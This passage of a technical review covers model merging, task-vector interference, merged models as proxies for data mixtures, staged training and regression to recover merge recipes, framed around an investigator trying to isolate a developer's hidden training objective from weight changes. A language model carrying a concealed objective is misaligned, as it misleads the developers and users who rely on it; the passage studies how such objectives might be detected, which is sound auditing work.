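Tasks may also overlap more in supervised fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning, and *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. It assumes that every answer's gradient contains the same dominant direction μ, plus a part specific to that answer. Supervised fine-tuning adds these gradients, so μ remains in every task's total. GRPO first multiplies each gradient by the answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Advantages within a group sum to zero, so μ cancels. With advantages 1, 1, −1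 and −1, for example, the shared part is μ + μ − μ − μ = 0.

The theory depends mostly on the assumption of one shared direction. The near-zero similarities in *DivMerge* fit that assumption poorly, since those models were fine-tuned on ordinary task datasets. They don't strictly contradict it, because the theory concerns gradients at one point, while a task vector accumulates changes over many training steps.

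### Merged models as stand-ins for data mixtures

To choose how much maths, code and general text to train on, developers normally train a model on each candidate mixture. If weight updates are additive, they could instead train one model per dataset and average the models' weights, using the mixture's proportions as coefficients. Each new mixture would then require only an evaluation.

In *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging*, Na, Magnusson and colleagues (2024) used models of 130 million parameters that shared 42 billion tokens of initial training (a token is a word or part of a word). They trained each model further on about a billion tokens from one academic field or one area of Wikipedia. They then averaged two or three of these models and compared the result with a model trained on the combined data, using perplexity, which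 is lower when a model predicts text better. On text from outside the training domains, the perplexities of the averaged and the jointly trained models had a correlation of 0.95 to 0.99.

Averaging the separate models' perplexities, without merging the models, already gave correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. Much of the agreement therefore reflects which datasets are useful rather than how their updates combine. Merging also worked less well when the models had trained for unequal lengths of time. In one such test the correlation was 0.79, and it rose to 0.98 when the researchers built the averages from equally trained pieces. They did not vary the proportions of the data.

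In *Decouple Searching from Training*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) divided their data into seven sets and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each, always mixed with an equal amount of general text. They also trained 96 reference models on different mixtures of the data, with 50 billion tokens each, and checked whether merging the separate models gave the same ranking of mixtures. When the separate models had trained on 30 billion tokens, the average rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 means the same order. Among the best quarter of mixtures, it was 0.59. Without the general text, the correlation across all mixtures was clearly lower, perhaps because the shared data had kept the separate models close together.

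In *MergeMix*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) used larger models, with 8 and 16 billion parameters, of which 1.4 billion are active for any one token. They trained four specialists on 5 billion tokens each and used merged versions to predict the results of much longer runs. Across 12 fully trained mixtures, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.92 for overall scores, and ranged from 0.72 for language understanding to 0.98 for knowledge. With only 12 mixtures, the lower figures are imprecise. The mixture they selected averaged 58.4 on the benchmarks, against 57.9 for one that engineers had tuned by hand at about a hundred times the cost.

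Wang and colleagues also measured curvature, which causes the gap between joint and separate training. Each domain's gradient changed less when the weights moved in another domain's direction than when they moved in its own. They infer that the error from merging is relatively small. However, their formula for the error has two parts, one from each domain's effect on the others and one from its effect on itself. The second part arises because each specialist trains on its domain for the full number of steps and merging then scales its update down, whereas in the joint run the domain supplies only a fraction of each step. For any mixture, the coefficients in the two parts have the same total size, so low curvature between domains leaves the larger part of the error in place.

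### The gap grows with training

Li and colleagues tested the approximation more directly, with one maths dataset and one code dataset. They trained models on four mixtures of the two, merged separately trained models in the same proportions, and compared the scores. The table gives the merged model's score as a percentage of the jointly trained model's, averaged over the mixtures.

| Training tokens | Size of the weight change | Maths | Code |
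|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 3.1% | 104% | 97% |
| 10 billion | 6.9% | 96% | 81% |
| 30 billion | 10.1% | 82% | 75% |
| 50 billion | 10.5% | 79% | 75% |

The second column gives the total absolute change divided by the combined absolute size of the weights before and after training. A value of 10.5% means the average change was about a fifth of the average weight. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less data than 50 billion tokens, so the first row may represent it better.

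The gap between the merged and jointly trained models' code scores depended on the data mixture. The averages don't show this, but it matters for splitting. With 50 billion tokens and a mixture of 20% maths and 80% code, the merged model scored 33.2 on code, almost the same as the jointly trained model's 33.0. With 80% maths and 20% code, the merged model scored 14.3 and the jointly trained model 27.4. Reducing code from 80% to 20% of the data lowered the jointly trained model's code score by a sixth and the merged model's by more than half.

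A likely reason is that the model learns the most from the first examples of code. A fifth of 50 billion tokens is still 10 billion of code, enough for the model to learn much of what it would from the full dataset. Merging instead shrinks the whole code update to a fifth of its size. For the same reason, a hidden objective with a small share of the data can have a disproportionately large effect.

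### Why a good ranking does not mean matching weights

Merged models' scores can correlate perfectly with jointly trained models' scores and still be much lower, for example exactly 70% as high on every mixture. Li and colleagues' main experiment came close to this. The maths scores of merged models with 30-billion-token parts ranked the mixtures almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98, but averaged only 68% of the reference models' scores. Wang and colleagues also found a consistent offset between merged and trained models, and say their method predicts rankings, not absolute scores.

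Models with very different weights can also produce similar rankings. Li and colleagues trained small-budget models directly on the mixtures, and those trained on 12 billion tokens ranked the mixtures as well as the merged models did, with a correlation of 0.82, though there is no reason to expect their weights to equal those of models trained on 50 billion tokens. In Na and colleagues' experiments, merged models with 130 million parameters predicted the perplexities of jointly trained models with 1.1 billion parameters, with a correlation of 0.93.

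These results are enough for a developer choosing a mixture. But an investigator who wants to subtract one objective's contribution needs the merged weights themselves to be close to the jointly trained ones, which these rankings don't measure.

### Blended rewards

In the experiments so far, each example belonged to one dataset or task. A developer can also score every answer on several qualities and train on a weighted sum of the rewards. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) compared this with training one model per reward and averaging the weights. For summarising text, they fine-tuned one copy of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, on a reward for completeness and another on a reward for factual accuracy. They averaged the two copies' weights, varying the coefficient from 0 to 1, and for comparison trained models on different blends of the two rewards.

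Averaging models and training on blends offered similar trade-offs. Rame and colleagues summarised each set of trade-offs as an area of shortfall from an ideal point (lower is better). On news articles, the area was 0.367 for the averaged models and 0.340 for the models trained on blends. On Reddit posts, the averaged models were slightly ahead, with 1.176 against 1.186. The areas were equal for image captions, and averaging did better for image generation. These comparisons are of the rewards that the models achieved, so they show that averaging can reach about the same rewards as training on a blend, possibly with different weights and a different coefficient.

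Whether even the first training step is additive depends on the algorithm. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that under REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method, the gradient of a blended reward is the weighted sum of the separate gradients. To keep this property, they removed the usual penalty for drifting from the original model and effectively switched off clipping, which limits the size of each update.

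GRPO breaks the property because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose a model gives four answers to a prompt, which score (1, 1, 0, 0) on reward A and (1, 0, 1, 0) on reward B. Computed separately, the advantages are (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), which add up to (2, 0, 0, −2). The blended reward A + B is (2, 1, 1, 0), and its advantages are (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41), or 71% of the sum. On another prompt, where both rewards are (1, 1, 0, 0), the blended advantages are 50% of the sum. Because the reduction differs between prompts, the blended gradient generally points in a different direction from the sum of the separate gradients. Jeong and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because each prompt belongs to a single task.

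Some objectives may be hard to separate because they change the model in similar ways. Lu and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on maths problems, rewarding one only for accuracy, one only for clarity and one only for conciseness. They compared the models by KL divergence, a measure of how much two models' output probabilities differ. The accuracy and clarity models stayed close throughout, while the conciseness model moved steadily away from both.

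Lu and colleagues conclude that accuracy and clarity produce similar weight updates and that conciseness acts "orthogonally". KL divergence compares outputs, so it cannot establish either claim about weights. Different weight changes can produce similar outputs, and two models also stay close to each other if neither moves far from the base model. The clarity reward was also narrow, checking for explicit reasoning steps, such as the words "first" and "second", which a model solving maths problems may write anyway.

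The relationship between objectives can also depend on the model, so an investigator can't assume that two objectives combine the same way from one model to another. The same researchers found that shorter answers consistently came with lower accuracy in Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

### Training in stages

If a model is fine-tuned in stages and a checkpoint is saved after each one, the total weight change can be split exactly into one part per stage, but each later part depends on the stages before it. For two stages, the parts are θ₁ − θ₀ and θ₂ − θ₁, where θ₀ is the base model's weights and θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights after the first and second stages.

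In the one-weight example from the previous section, where B's loss is four times as steep as A's, the order of training affects how much of the change is attributed to each objective. One step on A followed by one on B moves the weight by 0.10 and then by 0.36. In the opposite order, B moves it by 0.40 and then A by 0.06. Both orders end at 0.46, so the final models are identical, but A's share of the change is 22% in the first case and 13% in the second. If each stage runs to convergence, the objective trained first accounts for the entire change.

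The endpoint also generally depends on the order of training. After one step on each objective, the endpoints for the two orders differ by η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B), where η is the learning rate and g and H are an objective's gradient and Hessian at the base weights. In the example, this difference happens to be zero.

*ACLArena* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning on four domains in turn, starting with maths and then search. The weight changes that each stage added had cosine similarities with one another of at most 0.004 in absolute value. The total changes from the base model looked fairly similar after different stages, but each total includes the changes from all earlier stages. The total after search had a cosine similarity of about 0.57 with the totals after the two later stages, and 0.22 with the total after maths.

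If the updates from each stage are at right angles, the cosine similarity between two cumulative changes is the shorter length divided by the longer. A value of 0.22 then means that the change after maths and search was about 4.5 times as long as the change after maths alone. The similarity reflects how far each stage moved the weights, not whether maths resembles search. Anyone comparing published checkpoints should therefore subtract the previous checkpoint from each one, not the base model.

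*ACLArena* interprets the near-zero similarities as evidence that each domain follows an essentially independent direction. Random noise would also produce values near zero, and an update can be at right angles to an earlier one and still depend on it. A direct test would be to train the base model on search without training it on maths first, then compare the resulting update with the search update from the sequence. Reversing the order of two stages would also test for this dependence.

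This dependence limits what an investigator can remove. Subtracting the last stage's changes gives back a saved checkpoint, which is a model the developer trained. If the hidden objective came first, subtracting θ₁ − θ₀ from the final model leaves θ₀ + (θ₂ − θ₁), the base model plus the second stage's changes. No training run produced that model, and the second stage's changes may still carry traces of the first objective.

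## How objectives interfere when they share weights

A model made by adding separately trained task vectors is usually worse at each task than a model trained on that task alone. In *To See a World in a Spark of Neuron* (2025), Fang, Du and colleagues fine-tuned the text model T5-Large on seven language tasks. The seven separate models averaged 88.0%, and a single model trained on all seven tasks reached 88.1%, so one set of weights can hold all seven skills. But adding the seven task vectors to the base model gave only 59.7%, not far above the base model's own 53.1%.

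The loss comes from interference, the change that one task vector causes in another's intended effect. Crisostomi notes that the field has no formal definition of interference yet, and uses the term for any interaction between tasks that hinders merging. Researchers who merge models have every task vector and can see how two of them interfere, but an investigator who has only the weight difference Δ has to work from the result of that interference.

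### Opposite signs on the same weight

Suppose objective A changes two weights by (3, 1) and objective B changes them by (−2, 1), so the sum is (1, 2). The changes to the second weight reinforce each other, but the changes to the first mostly cancel. The first weight moves a third as far as it would under A alone, and in the opposite direction from B's change. Someone who later tries to split the sum sees only a change of 1 in the first weight and can't tell from it that larger changes cancelled.

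TIES-Merging (2023) resolves such conflicts before combining the vectors. *Orthogonal Yet Coupled* (2026) summarises its three steps. TIES first trims each task vector by setting its smaller changes to zero, commonly all but the largest 20%. For each weight, it then chooses the sign with the larger total magnitude. Finally, it averages only the changes that have this sign. If nothing in the example is small enough to trim, TIES chooses the positive sign for the first weight, and the result is (3, 1). This is A's vector, and B's change to the first weight has been discarded.

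TIES raised the T5-Large average from 59.7% with plain addition to 76.7%. Much of that gain probably came from making the update smaller, since plain addition summed all seven vectors at full size while TIES averaged them. When Fang and colleagues tuned the scaling factor on validation data, plain addition reached 74.6% and TIES 79.5%.

More recent evidence suggests that sign conflict is a poor explanation for failed merges of large language models. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) define interference on a weight as the variance of the specialists' changes to it. Changes of 3 and −3 have a variance of 9, and so do changes of 6 and 0. Averaging cancels the first pair completely but preserves half of the 6 in the second. The researchers therefore also calculate the share of total interference that comes from cancellation.

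Researchers studied 22 merges from four model families. Seven collapsed, most of them falling more than 10 points below the base model, and the other 15 stayed within about a point of it or improved. Measured sign conflict was higher in the harmless merges, the opposite of what we would expect if conflict caused collapse. Chance may explain this. By the researchers' formula, two unrelated vectors with normally distributed entries would have a cancellation share of about 0.36, and six of the eleven harmless pairs had shares between 0.32 and 0.35. Conflict at that level may show only that the two updates are largely unrelated.

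Sign conflicts may also be rarer after reinforcement learning. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the observation that reinforcement learning produces sparse task vectors, and two sparse vectors seldom change the same weight.

### Unequal sizes

A large task vector can hide a small one. Suppose objective A's vector is (10, 5) and objective B's is (−0.5, 1). They are at right angles, and their sum, (9.5, 6), has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with A's vector. An investigator who knows A's vector exactly can subtract it from the sum to find B's. But if the estimate of A's vector is 10% too short, the remainder is (0.5, 1.5), which is 45 degrees away from B's true direction.

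The size of the weight changes also predicted which of Lee and colleagues' merges would collapse. They score each merge as c√(I/K), where c is the merging coefficient, I is the average interference and K is the number of models. A fixed threshold on this score flagged five of the seven destructive merges and none of the harmless ones, then correctly predicted 12 of 14 further outcomes. But the average squared size of the specialists' changes, which ignores whether the specialists disagree, separated destructive from harmless merges about equally well. The result may therefore mainly show that models are risky to merge once they have moved far from the base.

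One of the two wrong predictions supports this reading. The researchers merged a coding model with its own instruction-tuned version, and the average score fell from the base model's 68.1 to 39.3. The very low interference score implies that the two task vectors were nearly identical, so the merge was close to adding half of one vector. The score therefore seems to have collapsed partway between the base model and a single specialist, without interference from a second objective.

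Longer training can push a pair past the threshold. Lee and colleagues trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts. At a fixed learning rate, the score grew roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens, and merging the two copies was still harmless after each had trained on a billion tokens. Further training at five times the learning rate improved each copy in its own domain, but the merged model fell 20.3 points below the base model.

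DARE, a method from 2024, reduces collisions between task vectors but makes each vector longer. It randomly drops a portion of each vector's entries, often 90%, and scales up the rest to keep the expected change the same. With 90% dropped, the remaining entries become ten times as large, and two such vectors both change only about 1% of the weights. But a tenth of the entries now have squares a hundred times as large, so each vector becomes about √10, or 3.2, times as long.

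Lee and colleagues compared these methods on a merge of a maths model and a coding model, both with 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Length relative to the plain average | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no merge | 0 | 68.0 |
| Plain averaging | 1.00 | 49.5 |
| TIES | 0.80 | 61.1 |
| DARE, 90% dropped | 2.85 | 30.0 |
| Plain average, shrunk | 0.022 | 68.1 |
| PRISM | 0.022 | 67.8 |

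PRISM, the researchers' own method, averages the task vectors, keeps about 0.1% of the entries and shrinks those. Scaling down the plain average worked equally well on these benchmarks, though PRISM did a few points better on coding tests. The benchmark average also favours any method that barely changes the model, because the base model scored higher than both specialists, which averaged 61.5 and 64.8. The length of the update isn't the only factor, since another method, Model Stock, made a shorter update than TIES and scored only 53.2.

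DARE leaves few weights with changes from both models, but it discards most of each model's changes. If it drops 90% of each model's changes before two models are merged, about 18% of the weights have a change from only one model, 1% from both and 81% from neither. Someone without the two models from before the merge still can't tell which one made a given change.

### Overlapping directions

Two objectives can interfere even when they change none of the same weights. In the small matrix from the first section, A contributed the rows (2, 1) and (0, 0), and B contributed (0, 0) and (1, 2). Their signs can't conflict, and the cosine similarity of the two contributions is 0, but both respond to similar inputs. On the input (2, 1), A's part produces (5, 0), and B's part adds an unwanted (0, 4). This overlap in the inputs they respond to is also why the SVD of the sum mixed A with B.

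Gargiulo, Crisostomi and others developed task singular vector merging to reduce this overlap. The method applies SVD to each task's change to a layer and keeps the components with the largest singular values. It then places all the tasks' input directions side by side in one matrix and their output directions in another. To make the directions within each matrix perpendicular, it computes that matrix's SVD, UΣVᵀ, and keeps only UVᵀ, a step that *Model Merging in the Essential Subspace* (2026) also uses. Combining the new directions with the original singular values gives the merged update.

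In the example, this procedure rotates the input directions (2, 1) and (1, 2) away from each other by equal angles, to (1, 0) and (0, 1). The output directions are already perpendicular. The merged matrix has 2.24 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere, which reduces the unwanted output on A's input from 4 to 2.24. Some interference remains because the method changes the updates but not A's and B's inputs, which still overlap. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) makes the general point that orthogonality must be measured with respect to each task's inputs. Ordinary orthogonality between weights is enough only if those inputs vary equally in all directions.

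WUDI-Merging, short for "Whoever started the interference should end it", tries to account for the inputs without having any data. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Whoever Started the Interference Should End It*, begin with everything in the merged update that did not come from task i:

δᵢ = τ_merged − τᵢ

They measure interference in a layer by the average squared length of δᵢx, where x is an input to that layer from task i. To replace the missing inputs, they use the task vector itself. In a linear layer, the gradient for each output is a multiple of the input, so each row of the task vector is approximately a weighted sum of the inputs it was trained on. Starting from the sum of the task vectors, WUDI uses gradient descent on each layer to reduce

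Σᵢ ‖(τ_merged − τᵢ)τᵢᵀ‖² / ‖τᵢ‖²

The approximation requires that a layer's inputs change little during fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues report that the cosine similarity between inputs before and after fine-tuning was above 0.6 in most layers. They describe this as high consistency, but inputs that meet this threshold can still differ in direction by up to about 53 degrees.

In the small example the approximation is exact, and WUDI removes the interference entirely.

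| Update | Output on A's input (2, 1) | Output on B's input (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | (5, 0) | (4, 0) |
| B alone | (0, 4) | (0, 5) |
| Sum | (5, 4) | (4, 5) |
| Task singular vectors | (4.5, 2.2) | (2.2, 4.5) |
| WUDI | (5, 0) | (0, 5) |

The WUDI matrix has rows (3.3, −1.7) and (−1.7, 3.3). Its norm is two-thirds larger than the sum's, and its effect on an input unlike either task's, such as (1, −1), is five times as large as the sum's. Cheng and colleagues reported that WUDI improved on other methods that use no data by an average of 10.9%, but in Lee and colleagues' tests on the maths and coding models, it diverged in every configuration.

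The same matrix shows why a jointly trained model is harder to split than a merged one. Suppose the layer's change starts at zero, and training minimises the squared error between the layer's output change and a target of (5, 0) on A's input and (0, 5) on B's. Gradient descent on either objective alone then gives exactly that objective's contribution above. Joint training gives the WUDI matrix, because it has to correct for how each objective's update changes the output on the other's input. The best combination of the two separate task vectors accounts for only 36% of the joint update's squared length. The rest consists of corrections that training on either objective alone would not make.

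A task can also depend on directions that its own training never changed. *PACT* (2026) calls damage to these directions hidden interference, and filters each task's update to protect the directions other tasks rely on. An investigator cannot find this dependence by comparing task vectors, because each vector contains only the changes from its own task's training.

### Shifts in later layers

Interference can also arise between layers. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and both weights start at 1. Objective A adds 2 to the first weight, and objective B adds 3 to the second. On an input of 1, the output is 1 for the base model, 3 with A's change, 4 with B's and 12 with both. If the effects were additive, the output with both changes would be 6. The weight changes are easy to separate here, but the other 6 comes from the two changes acting together, so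 it can't be attributed to either objective alone.

Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, measured such joint effects inside Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model. At each layer, Zhu compared the activations h with both task vectors added, with only one, and with neither:

cross-term = h_AB − h_A − h_B + h_base

In the example, this is 12 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 6. In the language model, most of the cross-term at any layer came from earlier layers, which passed it on and often amplified it. Erasing it had a lasting effect mainly near the output. When it was erased early, the later layers rebuilt it to 99% of its size.

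Yet these joint effects did not explain collapse. In collapsed merges, completely erasing the cross-term repaired none of the damage. Zhu concludes that the damage comes from the changes each task vector makes on its own. Lee and colleagues' failed merge of two nearly identical models fits this conclusion.

Interference can also show up on some prompts but not others. In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) compared a merged model's next-token predictions with those expected if the two vectors' effects on the model's output scores added up. They divided the discrepancy by the distance between the merged model's predictions and the base model's. On code prompts, this ratio was about 6 percentage points higher for a merge of code and safety training than for a merge of code and maths training, but on maths prompts the two ratios were almost the same.

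The difference between the two merges also depended on the prompt format. On a public set of code prompts, it was 6.9 points. It fell to 0.3 points when the researchers put the same prompts into the instruction template used in fine-tuning. In a chat template that the adapters had never seen, it was 12.5 points. Zhu's experiments suggest that the interaction is still present in the familiar template, but is a small fraction of the total because the template makes the individual vectors' effects so large. Someone who tests a proposed split only in the training format could therefore miss interference that appears in other formats.

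Related tasks interacted more than unrelated ones. A random direction of the same length barely interacted with the code vectors, with an interaction ratio of 0.1 to 0.5%. Two vectors trained on the same task from different random seeds had a ratio of 9.3% on code prompts, the highest of any pair in that comparison. Adding these two vectors doubles the movement in one direction, so curvature may account for part of the 9.3%.

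### Why orthogonal task vectors are not enough

Several merging methods try to make task vectors orthogonal. Xiong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Model Merging via Adaptive Weight Disentanglement*, give a theoretical reason. To a first approximation, adding the other tasks' vectors changes task i's loss by

Gᵢ ≈ Σ λⱼ ∇Lᵢ · τⱼ, summed over all j ≠ i

They then replace the gradient ∇Lᵢ with a negative multiple of τᵢ, since training moves the weights against the gradient. If all the task vectors are at right angles to each other, every term is zero. Their method therefore subtracts a shared vector from all the task vectors to bring them closer to right angles. On the smallest CLIP model, this beat TIES by 2.8 points.

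By the same formula, though, two task vectors that point in similar directions reduce each other's loss, so orthogonality is neutral and some overlap would be better. The approximation also leaves out curvature, which can make orthogonal updates harm each other.

In *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression* (2024), Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues tested whether tasks interfere because they change the same weights. They randomly divided a vision model's weights into eight equal groups and let each of eight tasks train only one group. No two tasks changed the same weight, so their task vectors were exactly orthogonal. Preventing this overlap didn't improve the merged model, which retained 76.6% of single-task accuracy after the task vectors were added, compared with 77.0% when the tasks were fine-tuned normally.

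Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) also conclude in *Task Vector Bases* that orthogonality does not guarantee good merging. They compressed eight task vectors into four, using either principal component analysis (PCA), which gives orthogonal components, or weighted averages of the originals. On one CLIP model, adding the PCA components gave 49.5% accuracy, below the base model's 55.4%, while adding the averages gave 66.6%. This is weaker evidence than Wang and colleagues' experiment because a PCA component's sign is arbitrary, so adding one may push the model away from a task.

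The same PCA components worked well when Zeng and colleagues used them together to reconstruct a task vector and subtract it. Accuracy on the task to be forgotten fell to 19.0%, compared with 21.3% when they subtracted the original vector. This result matters more for splitting because it shows that components can reconstruct a weight change well even if none of them is useful by itself.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for properties that predict successful merging in *Demystifying Mergeability*. They took all 190 possible pairs of 20 image-classification models and merged each pair by five methods, including TIES, DARE and task singular vectors. For every pair, they computed 28 measures from the weights, activations and gradients, then fitted a linear formula for each method to predict merging success from these measures. On pairs that included a task left out of the fitting, the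 correlation between predicted and actual success averaged 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the method and model, which corresponds to about 20 to 50% of the variation.

The strongest predictor was the distance between the two models' gradients. Models with more similar gradients merged better. Computing this distance requires a few examples of each task as well as the weights. Pairs also merged better when their task vectors were closer together and their strongest input directions overlapped more. These measures were related to merge quality in the same direction for all five methods, while other measures mattered more for some methods than for others.

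So similar objectives tend to merge well, although Zhu, Li and Cai found that the effects of same-task vectors were the least additive. Both findings can hold because a merged model can perform well even when its outputs are not the sum of two separate effects. But nearly parallel task vectors are hard to separate, so a successful merge may be especially difficult to split.

### Whether merging destroys information

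The sum of several task vectors does not determine them, but it may still contain enough of each one to reproduce its behaviour, given some outside help. Wang and colleagues found strong support for this with TALL-masks, a method that chooses which entries of the summed vector to keep for each task. It keeps an entry if

|τ_t| ≥ λ_t |τ_sum − τ_t|

τ_t is the original task vector and λ_t is a threshold that the researchers tune for that task. All other weights return to their base values. Suppose A's vector is (3, 0.5) and B's is (−1, 4), with the sum (2, 4.5). With a threshold of 1, A's mask keeps the first entry and gives (2, 0), while B's keeps the second and gives (0, 4.5). Both are rough approximations of the original vectors.

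The masked models recovered more than 99% of single-task accuracy on vision benchmarks. For 20 tasks, the base model, the summed vector and the masks took 8.2 GB of storage, compared with 57 GB for the separate models. A mask can only keep or delete an entry in the summed vector, so it can't restore a change that has cancelled to zero. The high accuracy therefore suggests that complete cancellation rarely mattered in these models.

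But TALL-masks needs each original task vector to compute its mask, validation examples to choose the threshold, and the identity of the task whenever someone uses the model. Anyone who has the original vectors does not need to split the sum. The mask also adds one bit of information per weight, so the recovered accuracy does not show how much of a task vector the sum contains by itself.

The masks also revealed weights that mattered to only one task. Wang and colleagues call these weights "selfish" and remove them in another method, Consensus Merging, which improved on plain addition by 4.9 points on 20 vision tasks. An investigator would want to keep these weights because each would point to a single objective, so removing them makes the merged model harder to split.

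Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recover Task Experts from a Multi-Task Merged Model*, start from a merged model and recover over 95% of the original specialists' performance. Their method, ReTeX, trains a small module to produce a correction βₜ for each task, so that

θ_merged + βₜ ≈ θₜ

The training target θₜ is the original specialist. After training, the user can delete the specialists and keep only the merged model and the module. ReTeX also stores a summary of the merged model's activations on 64 training inputs per task, which it uses to recognise which task a new input belongs to.

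Jung and colleagues describe this as undoing interference, but any model equals the merged model plus some correction. The module learns the correction from the specialist's weights and stores it in compressed form. The experiment shows that a low-rank correction can restore most of the performance, but it does not show that the correction could be worked out from the merged model alone.

Neither method therefore shows that blind splitting is possible. An investigator who has only the sum (2, 4.5) could apply four different masks, but couldn't tell from the sum which one approximates A. Examples of A's task would help the investigator choose, but the investigator has no such examples for a hidden objective, and a real model with p weights has 2ᵖ possible masks.

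## Recovering the recipe of a merge when the candidate parents are known

A merged model is much easier to split when the models that went into it are public. An investigator can download each candidate, compute its task vector, and look for how much of each vector is needed to reproduce the merged model.

### The calculation on three weights

Suppose a base model has three weights, and two public fine-tuned versions differ from it by (3, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1). A model of unknown origin differs from the same base by (1.8, 0.8, 1.0). If it is a merge of the two, with coefficients a and b, then

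a(3, 0, 1) + b(0, 2, 1) = (1.8, 0.8, 1.0)

The first weight gives 3a = 1.8, so a is 0.6. The second gives 2b = 0.8, so b is 0.4. The third weight gives a + b = 1.0, which these values satisfy.

In real models, no coefficients satisfy every equation because of rounding and later training. The investigator therefore uses least squares to find the coefficients that leave the smallest residual, which is the part of the target's weight difference that the candidates don't explain. The full procedure is to subtract the base from the target and from every candidate, run the regression, and then check the size of the residual and how similar the candidates are to each other.

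The regression assumes that the merge is a linear combination of its parents. This is exactly true of averaging and task arithmetic. It is nearly true of slerp (spherical linear interpolation), which moves from one model to another along an arc, because two fine-tuned versions of one base are so close that the arc is almost straight. TIES and DARE violate the assumption for individual weights, but Bin Adil and Aamir argue that these errors average out. That is reasonable for DARE, which scales up the entries it keeps, but TIES can bias the estimated coefficients. In the previous section's example, TIES merged (3, 1) and (−2, 1) into (3, 1), for which the regression gives coefficients of 1 and 0.

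### Why the base has to be subtracted first

Bin Adil and Aamir report that regression on the raw weights fails in practice. Fine-tuning changes a model so little that the raw weights of two versions are almost parallel. They report cosine similarities of 0.99 and above.

The small example shows how this can happen. If all three base weights are 100, the candidates are (103, 100, 101) and (100, 102, 101), and their cosine similarity is 0.9998. The target is (101.8, 100.8, 101.0). With exact data, a regression with separate coefficients for the base and the two candidates correctly gives 0 for the base and 0.6 and 0.4 for the candidates. If the target's third weight is too high by 0.1, about a thousandth of its value, the candidates' coefficients fall to 0.4 and 0.1, and the base's rises to 0.51.

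These three coefficients add up to 1.006. The excess of 0.006 looks negligible, but it multiplies weights of about 100 and so adds 0.6 to each of them, which the regression offsets by greatly reducing the candidates' shares. Requiring the coefficients to sum to one rules this out. The base's coefficient must then be 1 − a − b, and

(1 − a − b)θ_base + aθ_A + bθ_B = θ_base + a(θ_A − θ_base) + b(θ_B − θ_base)

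*THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), a technical report on language models for Thai and finance, uses the same identity to describe merging. Subtracting θ_base from the target and the right-hand side leaves a regression on the weight differences alone. With the same error of 0.1, this regression gives 0.61 and 0.42.

The constraint doesn't exclude any linear merge as long as the base is among the candidates. For instance, adding two task vectors at full size gives each parent a coefficient of 1 and the base −1. If the base is unavailable, the investigator can subtract one of the parents instead, but only if the merge's coefficients on the parents add up to one. Subtracting the first candidate leaves (−1.2, 0.8, 0) for the target and (−3, 2, 0) for the second candidate, which again gives a coefficient of 0.4.

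The raw regression does so badly here partly because the base overlaps strongly with the candidates' differences. If those differences were orthogonal to the base, both regressions would give the parents the same coefficients, apart from numerical error. Subtracting the base is still safer because the result doesn't depend on that overlap.

The regression on differences needs candidates that changed the weights in clearly different directions, and most do. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examined 176 language-model checkpoints from 16 families and found that updates from a shared base had an average cosine similarity of 0.023.

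The same geometry can identify the base when nobody has documented it. In the small example, the directions from the base to the two candidates are quite different, with a cosine similarity of 0.14. The directions from the first candidate to the base and to the second candidate have a similarity of 0.79, because both undo the first candidate's own training. The study therefore picked the checkpoint from which the directions to the others differed most. This was the true base in 15 of the 16 families, and in all 16 when the comparison used the strongest singular directions. The method also recognised most merges as descendants of the base, but it does not identify their parents.

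### Candidates that are too similar, or missing

If the second candidate is instead (3, 0.1, 1), its cosine similarity with the first is 0.9995. Merging the two with coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4 gives (3, 0.04, 1). If an error raises the middle entry to 0.09, the regression returns coefficients of 0.1 and 0.9. The residual is zero with or without the error, so it can't be used to detect the error. The two coefficients still add up to 1, so the investigator can trust the pair's combined share even though the division between them is unreliable.

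A missing candidate causes a different error. Without (0, 2, 1), the best coefficient for (3, 0, 1) is 0.64, and the residual is 40% as long as the target's weight difference. That large residual correctly suggests that something is missing.

The warning can disappear if the list includes a model related to the missing parent. Suppose it includes a checkpoint from halfway through the second parent's training, (0, 1, 0.5). The regression gives this checkpoint a coefficient of 0.8 and leaves no residual, although it was never part of the merge. The only sign of the error is the base's coefficient of −0.4, which ordinary task arithmetic can also produce. A real checkpoint would rarely lie exactly on the line between the base and the final model, so some residual would usually remain, but it might be small.

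### Reading published recipes from sampled weights

Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA, released in July 2026, runs the constrained regression without downloading whole models. It reads 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive entries from each weight matrix. It computes their positions from the matrix's role, layer and size, so it reads the same positions in any two models of the same shape. A linear relation that holds for every weight also holds for the sample, just as the first two weights were enough to find 0.6 and 0.4 above. Sampling a 7-billion-parameter model takes about two minutes and downloads 100 to 300 megabytes, compared with roughly 15 gigabytes for the full model.

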